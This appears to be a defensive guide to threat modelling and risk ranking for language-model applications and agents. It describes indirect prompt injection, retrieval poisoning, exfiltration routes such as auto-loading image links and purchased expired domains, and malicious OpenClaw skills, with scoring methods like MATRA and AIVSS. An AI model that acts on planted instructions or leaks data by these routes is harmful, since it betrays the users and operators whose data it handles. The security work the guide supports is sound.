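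## Which attacks on language-model applications and agents can an outsider carry out?

An outsider can attempt prompt injection on almost any application built on a language model, and only needs a way to get text to the model. The harm depends on what the system can read, send and change. Researchers have used prompt injection to make many commercial products leak data. The clearest evidence of criminals attacking agents involves malicious add-ons that users installed themselves, which is a simpler attack.

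### Why indirect prompt injection needs so little

An indirect prompt injection takes five steps, and the attacker carries out only the first:

1. The attacker writes an instruction and leaves it somewhere the system will read, such as an email, a support ticket or a web page.
2. A user makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary.
3. The system fetches the attacker's text because it seems relevant.
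4. The system joins its standing instructions, the user's request and the fetched text into one sequence, and passes it to the model.
5. The model may follow the attacker's instruction along with the others.

The attacker needs no account, no copy of the model and no knowledge of machine learning.

Model developers rank these sources by authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the ranking from several companies' documents. The operator's instructions carry more authority than the user's message, and retrieved documents, web pages and tool results carry none. But a model sometimes gives the operator's authority to text that looks as if it came from the operator. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but can't eliminate it.

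In two public contests, only about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted achieved their goal. But an attacker who can make many attempts may still succeed. If each of 50 support tickets had an independent 2% chance of working, the attacker would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^50). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one wording will often resist a similar one. An attacker who never sees the output also learns little from a failure.

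### Chat alone

If an application is just a chat window, with no documents, tools or memory, attacks come mainly through the user's own messages. Someone else can get text in only if the user pastes or uploads it. Images can also carry an attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test of a model that accepts pictures. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the instructions on an image.

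The harm is usually small because the attacker sees only their own conversation. They might extract the standing instructions, which matters if they contain a password or an unpublished discount code. They might also embarrass the company. The Economist, quoted in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that the delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found that they could make it swear.

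Few consumer chatbots are still this simple. Claude's ordinary chat, for example, remembers earlier conversations and can read web pages, so for security purposes it is an agent.

### Chat with retrieval

If an application uses retrieval, an outsider can also attack through any document that ends up in its document store, even one that contains false information but no instructions. For example, a fraudster could file a ticket thanking the online shop for its new refund hotline and giving their own phone number as the hotline's. If the assistant later retrieves that ticket, it may pass the number on to other customers. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss the ticket because it contains none.

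Attackers can sway an agent more effectively with false information than with planted instructions. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, studied systems that search the web many times and then write a report with citations. They planted web pages that introduced an invented criterion for comparing options, and the agents tended to research and judge the options by that criterion. Across 3,520 sandboxed runs, the attacker's option became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. With the same budget, prompt injection and pages optimised for AI search achieved almost nothing.

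The attacker may be able to edit an existing page instead of creating a new one. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers changed about 13 words on one frequently retrieved page of user-written content. Agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. But none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product, so it is unclear how well those products would resist it.

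Cleaning up afterwards can also be difficult. OWASP warns that deleting a document doesn't automatically delete the passages, embeddings and saved answers that the system made from it, so customers could keep getting the fraudster's phone number after staff had deleted the ticket. If the system doesn't record which passages it used for each answer, the shop can't tell which customers to warn.

### An agent with tools

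Tools give an outsider more ways to reach an agent and more ways to do harm. An agent reads the descriptions of its tools, the results they return, and whatever it has saved in memory. Some agents also accept add-ons written by strangers.

An agent acts with its own permissions, which may be broader than those of the person whose text it is following. The shop's assistant, for example, can open other people's tickets, which a customer can't do. OWASP recommends putting access rules in the surrounding software, as with the limit on the shop's emails. Some developers instead tell the model whose records it may show.

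An attack can persist in an agent's memory. MITRE found that OpenClaw, the open-source agent it investigated in February 2026, stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way. It didn't record how far to trust each item, and nothing expired. A sentence from a web page that the agent read on Monday could therefore influence what it did on Friday, even if the page had gone. The shop can avoid most of this by clearing the assistant's memory after each conversation. A personal assistant is harder to protect because people want it to remember things.

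### Several agents

When several agents share a job, an outsider may need to reach only one of them. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads tickets and another that issues refunds on the first one's advice. The refund agent never sees the tickets, but the ticket reader may repeat a malicious instruction from a ticket in its summary. The refund agent may give that instruction more weight because it came from inside the system. Instructions can also spread through memory that the agents share.

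Splitting the work between agents helps if the software connecting them limits what they can pass on. For example, it could accept only an order number and an amount, and check both against the shop's records. OWASP advises that an agent that trusts a second agent should not automatically trust everything the second one trusts. It also singles out the coordinating agent as a valuable target.

Some attacks in the research literature require access that an outsider doesn't have. In one study, the attacker intercepts and changes messages between agents. If the agents all run on one company's servers, an outsider would have to break in first, so the attack fails the test of whether the attacker can reach the target. It might pass if the agents belong to different companies and communicate over the internet.

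### Two quick tests for a design

The lethal trifecta is the combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out (Willison, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). The shop's assistant meets all three conditions. A team can check a diagram of its own system for them.

The trifecta covers only leaks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens it to include other harmful actions, such as deleting files or buying things. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

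- A: it processes inputs that may not be trustworthy.
- B: it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

| Properties | Example | What the designer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the customer's details | A person confirms each booking, and the agent can't visit web addresses it has made up |
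| A and C | A research assistant that browses any site and fills in forms | The browser has no saved logins and little private data |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | The agent reads only material from trusted authors |

An agent can sometimes change pairs during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets access to internal systems.

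Willison likes the rule but objects that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. If an agent reads public comments and updates the shop's home page, a malicious comment could make it publish a link to a fraudulent site, even if the agent has no access to private data. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misleading answers or an agent's own mistakes, and that people may approve warnings without reading them.

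Some evidence supports that last worry. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test with 1,053 paid developers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, it replaced one routine permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic estimated that its automatic mode, which decides for itself which commands to allow, would have blocked 89%. Anthropic was promoting that mode at the time, and a clerk who checks refunds for a living might do better than a developer who has already clicked "yes" many times that day. Still, if the shop relies on staff to approve refunds, it should occasionally include a false request to see whether they catch it.

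### When nothing can be sent out

In OWASP's example, an injection stays theoretical because the agent has no way to send data out. The reasoning is sound, but it is easy to assume wrongly that an agent can't send data out.

If the chat window loads images automatically, an attacker can send stolen data out by putting it in the address of an image link. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the model needs no tools. An ordinary link also works if the user clicks it.

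Developers know about this and often restrict where a system can connect. In the cases below, which Willison collected, researchers bypassed these restrictions.

| Reported | Product | Restriction | How the data could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Images could load only from approved domains | One approved domain had expired, so the researchers bought it |
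| January 2026 | Claude Cowork | The agent could contact only listed domains | The list included Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could also have an account |
| May 2026 | Microsoft Copilot Cowork | The agent could email only the user without approval | The messages could load images from outside |
| July 2026 | Claude chat | The agent couldn't visit addresses it had made up | It could follow links on a page, and the order in which it followed them spelled out the data |

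The shop was considering whether to let its assistant email only the current customer. The Copilot case shows that this restriction works only if the emails can't contain outside images or links to unapproved sites.

In the July case, a researcher obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. Salesforce corrected its list and blocked links to untrusted domains. Willison's 2025 article lists more than a dozen other affected products. According to the article, the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out.

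In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing connections. It doesn't stop injections from reaching the model. OpenAI's head of security said it was meant for people at higher risk, because it makes the product less useful. Willison thinks outgoing connections are the right thing to restrict, but takes the setting as a sign that ChatGPT's defaults don't fully protect against data theft.

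Before a team marks an injection as theoretical on these grounds, it should list every connection that the system or the user's screen can make, including images, links, search queries, file uploads and messages to the user. The team can also put a harmless made-up word in a private document, try to extract it, and check whether it appears in the outgoing traffic.

### Simple attacks on whole systems

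Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. They recommend starting with the harm an attacker might want to cause and working backwards to how they could cause it.

Many of the team's attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions a product had. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. Testing the model alone would probably have missed this attack, because the attack also depended on the functions and on somewhere to run the script.

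This is one company's experience, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how often each kind of attack succeeded. But an experiment on defences supports the same conclusion. Researchers can use gradients to calculate a string of near-nonsense characters that makes a model comply with a request. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study that tested this method and others against 12 published defences. The attackers, who could adapt their attempts to each defence, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Gradient methods were the least effective of the three automated approaches. The 500 people in a contest with a $20,000 prize fund defeated every defence.

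Optimised nonsense could become more important if models get better at resisting plain-language attacks. A July 2026 test suggests that some have. A company hired by Anthropic tried 72 indirect injection scenarios on coding agents, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. But with only 72 scenarios, a rate of up to about 4% is hard to rule out. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that the mode could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of setting up a project. The shop also can't assume that the result applies to its assistant, which may use a different model without these protections.

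Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that some techniques can be dropped because a model may lack the abilities they depend on. For example, attackers can disguise instructions in an encoding such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. A small model may be unable to read it, so testing it this way would probably waste time. Larger models often can, and they also tend to follow instructions better, which may make them easier to manipulate.

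### OpenClaw, from demonstrations to crime

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. It became popular very quickly in January 2026. MITRE's investigation covered four cases:

| Date in 2026 | Way in | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control panels that their owners had left open to the internet | Read credentials for connected services and take full control inside the agent's container |
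| 26 January | A malicious add-on, or "skill", in a public registry | Run code on the user's computer |
| 1 February | A link to a malicious web page | Change the agent's settings and take over the computer after one click |
| 3 February | Hidden instructions on a web page | Make the agent run a script and keep taking commands from a remote server |

The techniques that recurred were direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. An attacker who can change the configuration can turn off the requests for the user's approval, so keeping the settings where the agent can't edit them would make several of these attacks harder.

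MITRE suggests using frequency and maturity to judge which techniques are most likely. But all four cases came from researchers, so the frequencies partly depend on what researchers chose to try. In the second case, the researchers exploited flaws in the registry to make their skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. Because they exploited those flaws, the download count may not reflect how many people chose the skill.

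Criminals did use the registry. Conscia, a security vendor, describes a campaign with 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the registry. Most of these skills installed a program that steals data from Macs. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five more that were still available between February and May 2026. Two stole data, one was too large for the registry's scanners to check, and two made money through the agent itself. Of those last two, one inserted affiliate links, which earn their owner a commission, and the other did front-running, or trading ahead of someone else's order. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts that published them.

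Most of these skills were ordinary malware distributed through a new channel, much like the malicious model files on Hugging Face. The attackers only had to publish something that users would install. This is a realistic threat to anyone whose agent accepts add-ons from strangers, but it doesn't apply to the shop's assistant, which has a fixed set of tools.

There is less evidence about criminals' success with prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000. They also cite Google's finding that malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures show that people are attempting prompt injection, but not how often they succeed. Companies have also confirmed several serious weaknesses. One, called EchoLeak, could let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot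 without the victim clicking anything. In September 2025 Willison said that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, but he expected that somebody would.

### Which threats to agents researchers have tested

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and sorted the threats into 32 families. It then looked more closely at 22 studies that had attacked a working agent and published code, prompts or data. Sixteen of these tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Ten of the 11 benchmarks in the review also used single agents. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence.

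| Threat | Evidence in the selected studies |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Many experiments |
| Malicious tools and tool results | Many experiments, some with real tools |
| Poisoned memory | Several experiments, but few on whether the effect lasts into later sessions |
| Attacks that spread between agents | A few experiments, with very different setups |
| Attacks that develop over a long task | Very few experiments |
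| Tricking the people who supervise an agent | Little testing |
| Compromised suppliers and add-ons | Little testing |

The review required public materials, so it leaves out some experiments. Baek and colleagues stress that these gaps apply to their selection, not to the whole field.

AgentLAB, a benchmark with 644 attacks in 28 environments, is an exception to the lack of long tests. In its memory tests, the attacker plants something in one phase and exploits it in a later one. This is closer to how a poisoned memory would do harm than what happens in a test that ends as soon as the agent saves the attacker's text.

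The results for groups of agents are hard to apply to a new system. In one study, agents that passed messages along a chain were especially vulnerable to tampering. In another, chains leaked less private data than most other layouts. The attacker had different powers in each study, and the studies measured different harms, so neither shows which layout is safest overall.

Success rates also need careful reading. Baek and colleagues distinguish between changing a model's response, changing what an agent decides to do, and causing a real effect outside the agent. In the shop's case, the assistant might repeat an odd phrase from a ticket, try to email a customer's data to a stranger, or actually send the email. A paper might count any of these as success, but the shop loses data only in the last case.

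Many other threats come from reasoning about how agents work. Nguyen and colleagues scored security frameworks against 193 threats, which began as about 1,700 suggestions from a language model. When they published, they were still searching the literature for evidence on each threat. In one of the threats, an attacker submits a dangerous request late on a Friday to a system that approves requests automatically if nobody responds in time.

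Such a threat can be realistic even if researchers haven't tested it. Compromised add-ons get little attention in the studies that Baek and colleagues selected, and Luo and colleagues found no study of deep research agents in which the attacker controlled a supplier. Yet criminals used malicious add-ons to attack OpenClaw's users. A team can still apply the four tests to an untested threat. The Friday attack, for example, works only if unanswered requests go through, and an engineer can check that setting in a few minutes.

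## How should a team rank the techniques that remain?

A team should rank techniques by how likely each one is to succeed against its own system and how much harm it would do. The four tests show which techniques are realistic, but not which to deal with first. For example, the five techniques that are realistic against the online shop include overloading the support assistant and making it email data to strangers. An overload might cost the shop a few hundred dollars in fees, while a leak of other people's tickets could drive away customers and lead to a fine.

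The people who run the business can usually estimate the harm. Likelihood is harder to estimate, and OWASP lists the factors that risk standards commonly use:

- access: how easily an attacker can reach the way in
- skill and cost: the ability, tools and money the attack takes
- susceptibility: how often the attack would get past the system's existing controls
- motive: what the attacker stands to gain
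- the chance of being caught
- the number of possible attackers
- past incidents and attempts

The four tests treat access, skill and motive as yes-or-no questions. To rank techniques, a team has to judge how much access and skill each one requires and how strong an attacker's motive would be. For example, anyone can file a ticket with the shop, at almost no risk of arrest. To poison the bank's classifier through customer feedback, a gang would need many accounts, each of which could lead the police to someone.

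### Published rankings

A team could use a published ranking, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, instead of making its own. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert vote behind the 2026 list, in which about 29 practitioners voted on 20 candidate risks, with a ranking based on 6,639 incident records. The two rankings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with an uncertainty interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

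| Risk | Rank by expert vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning an agent's memory | 4 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |

The incident ranking is weak evidence of what attackers do most, because 6,297 of the records came from databases of software flaws, which also list flaws that nobody has exploited. Lambros and Wilson suggest that defences stop many prompt injections, and that memory poisoning is too new to have left many records. The published list gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, which seems sensible given these problems.

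Neither ranking is about a particular system. The shop, for example, can rank memory poisoning near the bottom if its assistant keeps no memory between conversations.

### How MATRA works

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, describe a method for ranking the risks of one particular agent. It has five main steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the data flows, showing the system's parts, its data stores, the outsiders who communicate with it, and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted areas. The diagram also helps the team list its assets, such as databases and passwords.
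2. Choose the threat sources. The team keeps only attackers with a credible motive and a path to the system, and adds accidents.
3. Rate the harm. For each asset, the owner decides whether a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do low, moderate or high harm. The team turns these ratings into specific outcomes, such as "customer records leak".
4. Build an attack tree for each outcome.
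5. Score each attack vector, then combine the scores.

Van hamme and colleagues apply the method to an invented but realistic business. A developer who runs an online booking service uses OpenClaw, the open-source agent that researchers and criminals attacked in early 2026. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent answers customers' emails, runs commands on the developer's computer, and can read and change the customer database.

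The business has seven assets and four threat sources: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents. Eight of the nine remaining outcomes would cause high harm, so the ranking depends mostly on likelihood.

This is the attack tree for a customer who wants other customers' records, with the harmful outcome at the top and the main vectors at the bottom:

- Outcome: customer records leak
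  - Objective 1: control what the agent does
    - Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in an email attachment
  - Objective 2: get the data out
    - Through a tool: a command that uploads data, or an email
    - Through a link in the agent's Telegram message: an image that loads automatically, or a link that somebody has to click

The attacker has to achieve both objectives, but needs only one vector for each.

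To score a vector, the team first compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. The fit is high if the attacker has enough skill, moderate if they are one level short, and low if they are two levels short. The team then estimates the chance that the vector would get past the existing controls, and looks up the vector's likelihood in this table:

| Skill fit | Low chance of getting past controls | Moderate chance | High chance |
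|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within each objective, the team takes the highest likelihood, because an attacker will choose the easiest way. Across the objectives, it takes the lowest, because all of them must succeed. Counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the risk of a leak is:

risk = min(highest score for controlling the agent, highest score for getting data out) × harm

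The result can be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9. Van hamme and colleagues call 9 very high, 6 high, and 3 or 4 moderate.

### The malicious customer

The customer in this example has low skill, and a leak would do high harm. The table shows three versions of the system: the default, one that runs the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network connection, and one that also restricts who the agent can email and removes suspicious links from its messages. The individual scores assume that each way of getting data out requires moderate skill, an assumption that reproduces the published totals.

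| | Default | Sandbox | Sandbox, restricted email and cleaned links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through a support email | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Upload by command | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Email | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Image that loads automatically | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Link that needs a click | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest score for getting data out | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Lower of the two objectives | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Risk (multiplied by harm of 3) | 9 | 9 | 3 |

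The sandbox blocks the upload, but the risk stays at 9 because the email tool runs outside the sandbox and Telegram still loads images. Blocking both of these routes as well reduces the risk to 3. Injection remains likely because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

The method is useful here because it shows that closing one of several exits isn't enough. But the final 3 looks optimistic for three reasons.

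Restricting email may not keep the data from this attacker, who is a customer, because an agent that can still reply to customers can put other people's records in a reply. Blocking replies as well would leave the agent of little use for customer support. The developer could instead approve each reply, or the software could let the agent see only the records of the customer it is answering.

The agent also has a web browser, which runs outside the sandbox too. Neither added control would stop the agent from opening a web address that contains stolen data, so the developer would also need to restrict browsing.

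Finally, the score depends on a debatable judgement about skill. Van hamme and colleagues say the attack takes little more than a convincing message. If getting the data out requires only low skill, the customer's skill fit is high, so the likelihood is moderate even with strong controls, and the risk is 2 × 3 = 6.

### An accident with the database

MATRA also covers harm that involves no attacker. Suppose the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid" and cancels paid bookings too. Customers get false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

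Two things have to happen for this accident to do harm: the agent makes a mistake, and the database carries it out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the mistake as moderately likely. The agent can change anything in the database, so the likelihood that the database carries out the command is high:

min(2, 3) × 3 = 6

If the agent's database account can only read data, the second likelihood falls to low:

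min(2, 1) × 3 = 3

With a read-only account, the agent is just as likely to make the mistake, but the database rejects the command. The account would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, which the developer wanted it to do. If the agent has to make changes, Van hamme and colleagues suggest having a person confirm each one before it takes effect.

The fall from 6 to 3 also depends on how the method rates harm. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as moderate and deliberate damage as high, but the method's rules apply the higher rating to both. With the moderate rating, the risk of accidental damage would fall from 4 to 2. The read-only account would still halve the risk, but accidental damage would rank lower among the business's other risks.

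### Where the scores can mislead

Taking the highest score in each objective doesn't account for the number of vectors. In an invented example, an attacker has five independent ways to get data out, and each works 30% of the time. At least one works 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), but the rule still gives the objective a moderate score. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can understate risk in this way.

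Taking the lowest score across objectives can instead overstate the attacker's chance of achieving all of them. If two objectives each have an independent 50% chance of success, the lowest score is 50%, but the attacker achieves both only 25% of the time.

To offset the first problem, Van hamme and colleagues recommend also looking at all the feasible vectors together. In the customer example, the sandbox leaves the risk at 9 but closes one of the four exits in the tree. It is still useful, because lowering the risk to 3 requires closing that exit too.

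MATRA also doesn't score several of OWASP's likelihood factors, including the chance of being caught, the number of attackers, and past incidents. It uses motive and access to decide which attackers to consider, then scores skill and controls. A team can use the missing factors to break ties, which are common with only six possible scores. For example, Van hamme and colleagues give the leak a 9, and give the same score to an attack in which a competitor plants instructions on a web page to make the agent overload the database. The leak should probably come first, because a business has many more customers than competitors, and any customer can send an email.

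The ratings are expert judgements, and nobody attacked the example system to check them. Van hamme and colleagues kept the scales coarse and recorded each rating so that others can see which ones they disagree with. They applied the method to only one agent, so it may need changes for groups of agents that can pass an attack to one another.

### Comparing the cost of defences

A team also needs to know which defences are worth buying. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) use attack trees to assess a healthcare assistant. They rate likelihood and harm from 1 to 5, a finer scale than MATRA's, and multiply the two. They base likelihood on the technical difficulty of the attack and how much the attacker must know about the hospital's procedures. Like Van hamme and colleagues, they use the easiest path.

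A companion paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), adds defences to the trees and gives each one a cost level. It then compares sets of defences by how much harder each makes the attack for its cost. One set makes the system harder to reach, for example through stronger logins. Another tries to stop the attack after the attacker has reached the system, using defences such as prompt filtering. The paper reports that different attacks often pass through the same few points, so one defence can make several attacks harder.

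In the booking business, for example, restricting the agent's emails would help prevent both leaks and phishing messages to customers. The developer could reasonably do this before adding a defence against only one outcome, even if that outcome scores slightly higher.

### Scoring individual vulnerabilities

Companies that already score ordinary software flaws may want to score AI flaws the same way. The usual system is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor works out the basic score by answering eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether a user has to do something first. The organisation that maintains CVSS warns that the score measures severity, not risk.

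Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other systems to 56 attacks on language models. The scores varied little between attacks, so they would not help much with ranking. Part of this result may come from the method, because the researchers averaged scores from three language models, and averaging tends to reduce variation. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that CVSS distinguishes better between whole attack paths than between isolated attacks.

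OWASP has built a system for agents on top of CVSS, called AIVSS. Version 0.8 uses these formulas:

uplift = (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS score = (C + uplift) × M

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, powerful tools and long-term memory. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if neither is true. M is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

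In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the agent's features add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which gives a total of 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory, because fixing the original flaw would change little.

AIVSS does a poor job of separating OWASP's own ten examples. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven are critical and three are high. OWASP says never to average scores and to treat those in the same band as equal, so a team with these ten problems would still have to decide where to start.

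Evidence of real attacks also has almost no effect on the score. If criminals began using the goal-changing attack, its score would rise from 7.1 to 7.2. OWASP reasons that a prompt injection is often just text, so anybody can copy a demonstration. If nobody had demonstrated the attack, the score would be 4.7. The formulas don't include motive, the number of attackers or the chance of being caught.

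Strong defences multiply the score by 0.67, which reduces OWASP's highest example only to 6.7. OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional and will change as organisations report results. A team can reduce the score further by removing powerful tools from the agent, which lowers F and may also lower the CVSS score.

AIVSS may be useful for reporting an agent's flaws alongside a company's other software flaws. An attack tree is more useful for deciding what to defend first because it shows which change would break the attack. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method to go with AIVSS, and that method may help with this decision.

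### Whether assessors agree

The best evidence on whether raters agree comes from ordinary software flaws. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users, who answered some of the questions inconsistently even for very common flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 gave different severity ratings.

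Problems with the CVSS questions explained the errors better than participants' experience did. About 85% of participants thought the system was inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Agents are newer than the flaws participants scored, and their behaviour is harder to predict, so people are unlikely to agree more about them.

Assessors could disagree in the same way about OWASP's examples. In one, an employee poisons the documents that an agent retrieves. OWASP gives the agent a full point for self-modification, although its own definition requires that the agent can change its tools or the way it works, or write and run code. An assessor who gave it no points for this would get 8.4 instead of 8.9, which is still in the high band.

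When a team uses AI models as assessors, close agreement between them can give a false impression of certainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared language models with human experts at estimating how much AI would increase the risk from ransomware. The models' estimates differed less from one another than the experts' did, but the models sometimes predicted a smaller increase from an AI that could do harder tasks, which makes little sense.

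As a simple precaution, two people can rate the same attack tree separately and then compare results. They need to settle only the disagreements that change the final score. In the default booking system, rating the link that needs a click as low or moderate doesn't change the score, because email is already high. They do need to agree on whether the email restriction works, because the risk could be 3 or 9 depending on the answer.

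### Testing the ranking

A red-team test is most useful when it checks a rating like that one. Suppose the developer has restricted email, cleaned the links and now rates the risk of a leak as 3. A tester can give the agent the attacker's instructions directly, as if the injection had already worked, and try to extract a made-up customer record. If the record gets out easily by even one route, the score for that objective goes back to 3 and the risk to 9.

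Testing the exits separately also saves effort. An injection's success can depend on its wording and on chance, so estimating how often it works may take hundreds of attempts. A restriction on email recipients should block every unapproved address, so a few attempts may be enough to find a mistake. The developer should also run the whole attack from a real support email, in case the parts behave differently together.

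A successful test shows that the attack works on this version of the system, and roughly how much skill and time it took. It can also show whether anyone noticed, which helps the team estimate an attacker's chance of being caught. The team still has to judge the attacker's motive separately.

A failed test is weaker evidence. If 50 injection emails all fail, the true success rate could still be about 6%, even if the attempts were independent. If the rate is actually 1%, a tester who sends 50 emails will see no successes about 60% of the time, while an attacker who sends 300 will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. If the tester used 50 versions of the same trick, the result is even weaker evidence about other tricks.

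The tests also have to suit the system. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that success rates vary between sessions and that a banking chatbot needs tests about banking. A low success rate on a general set of harmful questions is therefore very weak evidence of whether the booking business's agent would leak records.

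A test of an agent may also need to continue across several tasks. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers, concludes that component tests and benchmarks aren't enough, because what matters is how an agent behaves over a whole sequence of actions. Only 14 of the papers were mainly about whether results hold up over time. If the booking agent keeps long-term memory, the test should span several sessions.

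OWASP advises recording the model version, configuration and assumed attacker with each test result. If the tester made a serious attempt, a failed attack might justify a lower rating for that version and that attacker, but it doesn't justify removing the control that stopped it. If the developer lifted the email restriction because no record had leaked, the test result would no longer apply.

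## When should a discarded technique be considered again?

A team should reconsider a technique when the fact that ruled it out changes. The bank with the fraud classifier can ignore data poisoning because outsiders can't add to its training set, but a developer could quickly make that possible without thinking about poisoning. Other exclusions rest on facts about attackers, such as how much skill an attack takes. Those are harder to track because an attack can get easier without the bank knowing.

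### A record of each exclusion

The bank's record for poisoning might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Poisoning the training data |
| Attackers considered | Card thieves and customers, with no inside access |
| Verdict | Inapplicable |
| Failed precondition | The attacker can add or change training examples |
| Evidence | The training program reads one fixed set of past transactions. An engineer checked who can write to it on 1 December 2026 |
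| Owner | The head of fraud modelling |
| Reopen if | The model starts learning from new payments or customers' replies, the bank buys data from outside, or anyone else gets permission to write to the set |

The owner should be someone who will hear about the change before it happens. For example, the head of fraud modelling would have to approve a plan to let the model learn from customers' replies, while the security team might only find out months later.

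Many exclusions share a reason, so the bank can group them in one record. For example, it can write "the model has no tools" and list under it every technique that needs tools. This takes much less paperwork than writing a separate record for each of a hundred exclusions.

### Events that reopen a verdict

| Event | Verdicts to reopen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Techniques that failed because the model couldn't act or send data out | The shop's assistant gets a calendar and can invite outside guests |
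| A new data source | Indirect prompt injection and planted documents | The assistant starts reading product reviews |
| A new supplier or host | Everything marked "supplier", and threats to the model file | The shop moves to an open-weight model on its own servers |
| Fine-tuning | Poisoning, model theft and privacy attacks | The shop trains a model on old support chats |
| A released or leaked model | Attacks that need a copy to calculate from or practise on | Someone posts the bank's classifier online |
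| A higher maturity label | Techniques judged theoretical for lack of a practicable route or a motive | A technique moves from "demonstrated" to "realized" |

A higher maturity label doesn't reopen an "inapplicable" verdict, since a real attack on somebody else's agent gives the bank's classifier no tools.

Upgrading to a newer model from the same supplier counts as a change of supplier. The newer model may be able to read disguised instructions that the old one couldn't, so the simplest response is to run the old tests again. Cunningham and Dotter describe code that stages prompt injection attacks on a company's chatbot and lets the tester choose the model. MITRE plans to release the code publicly.

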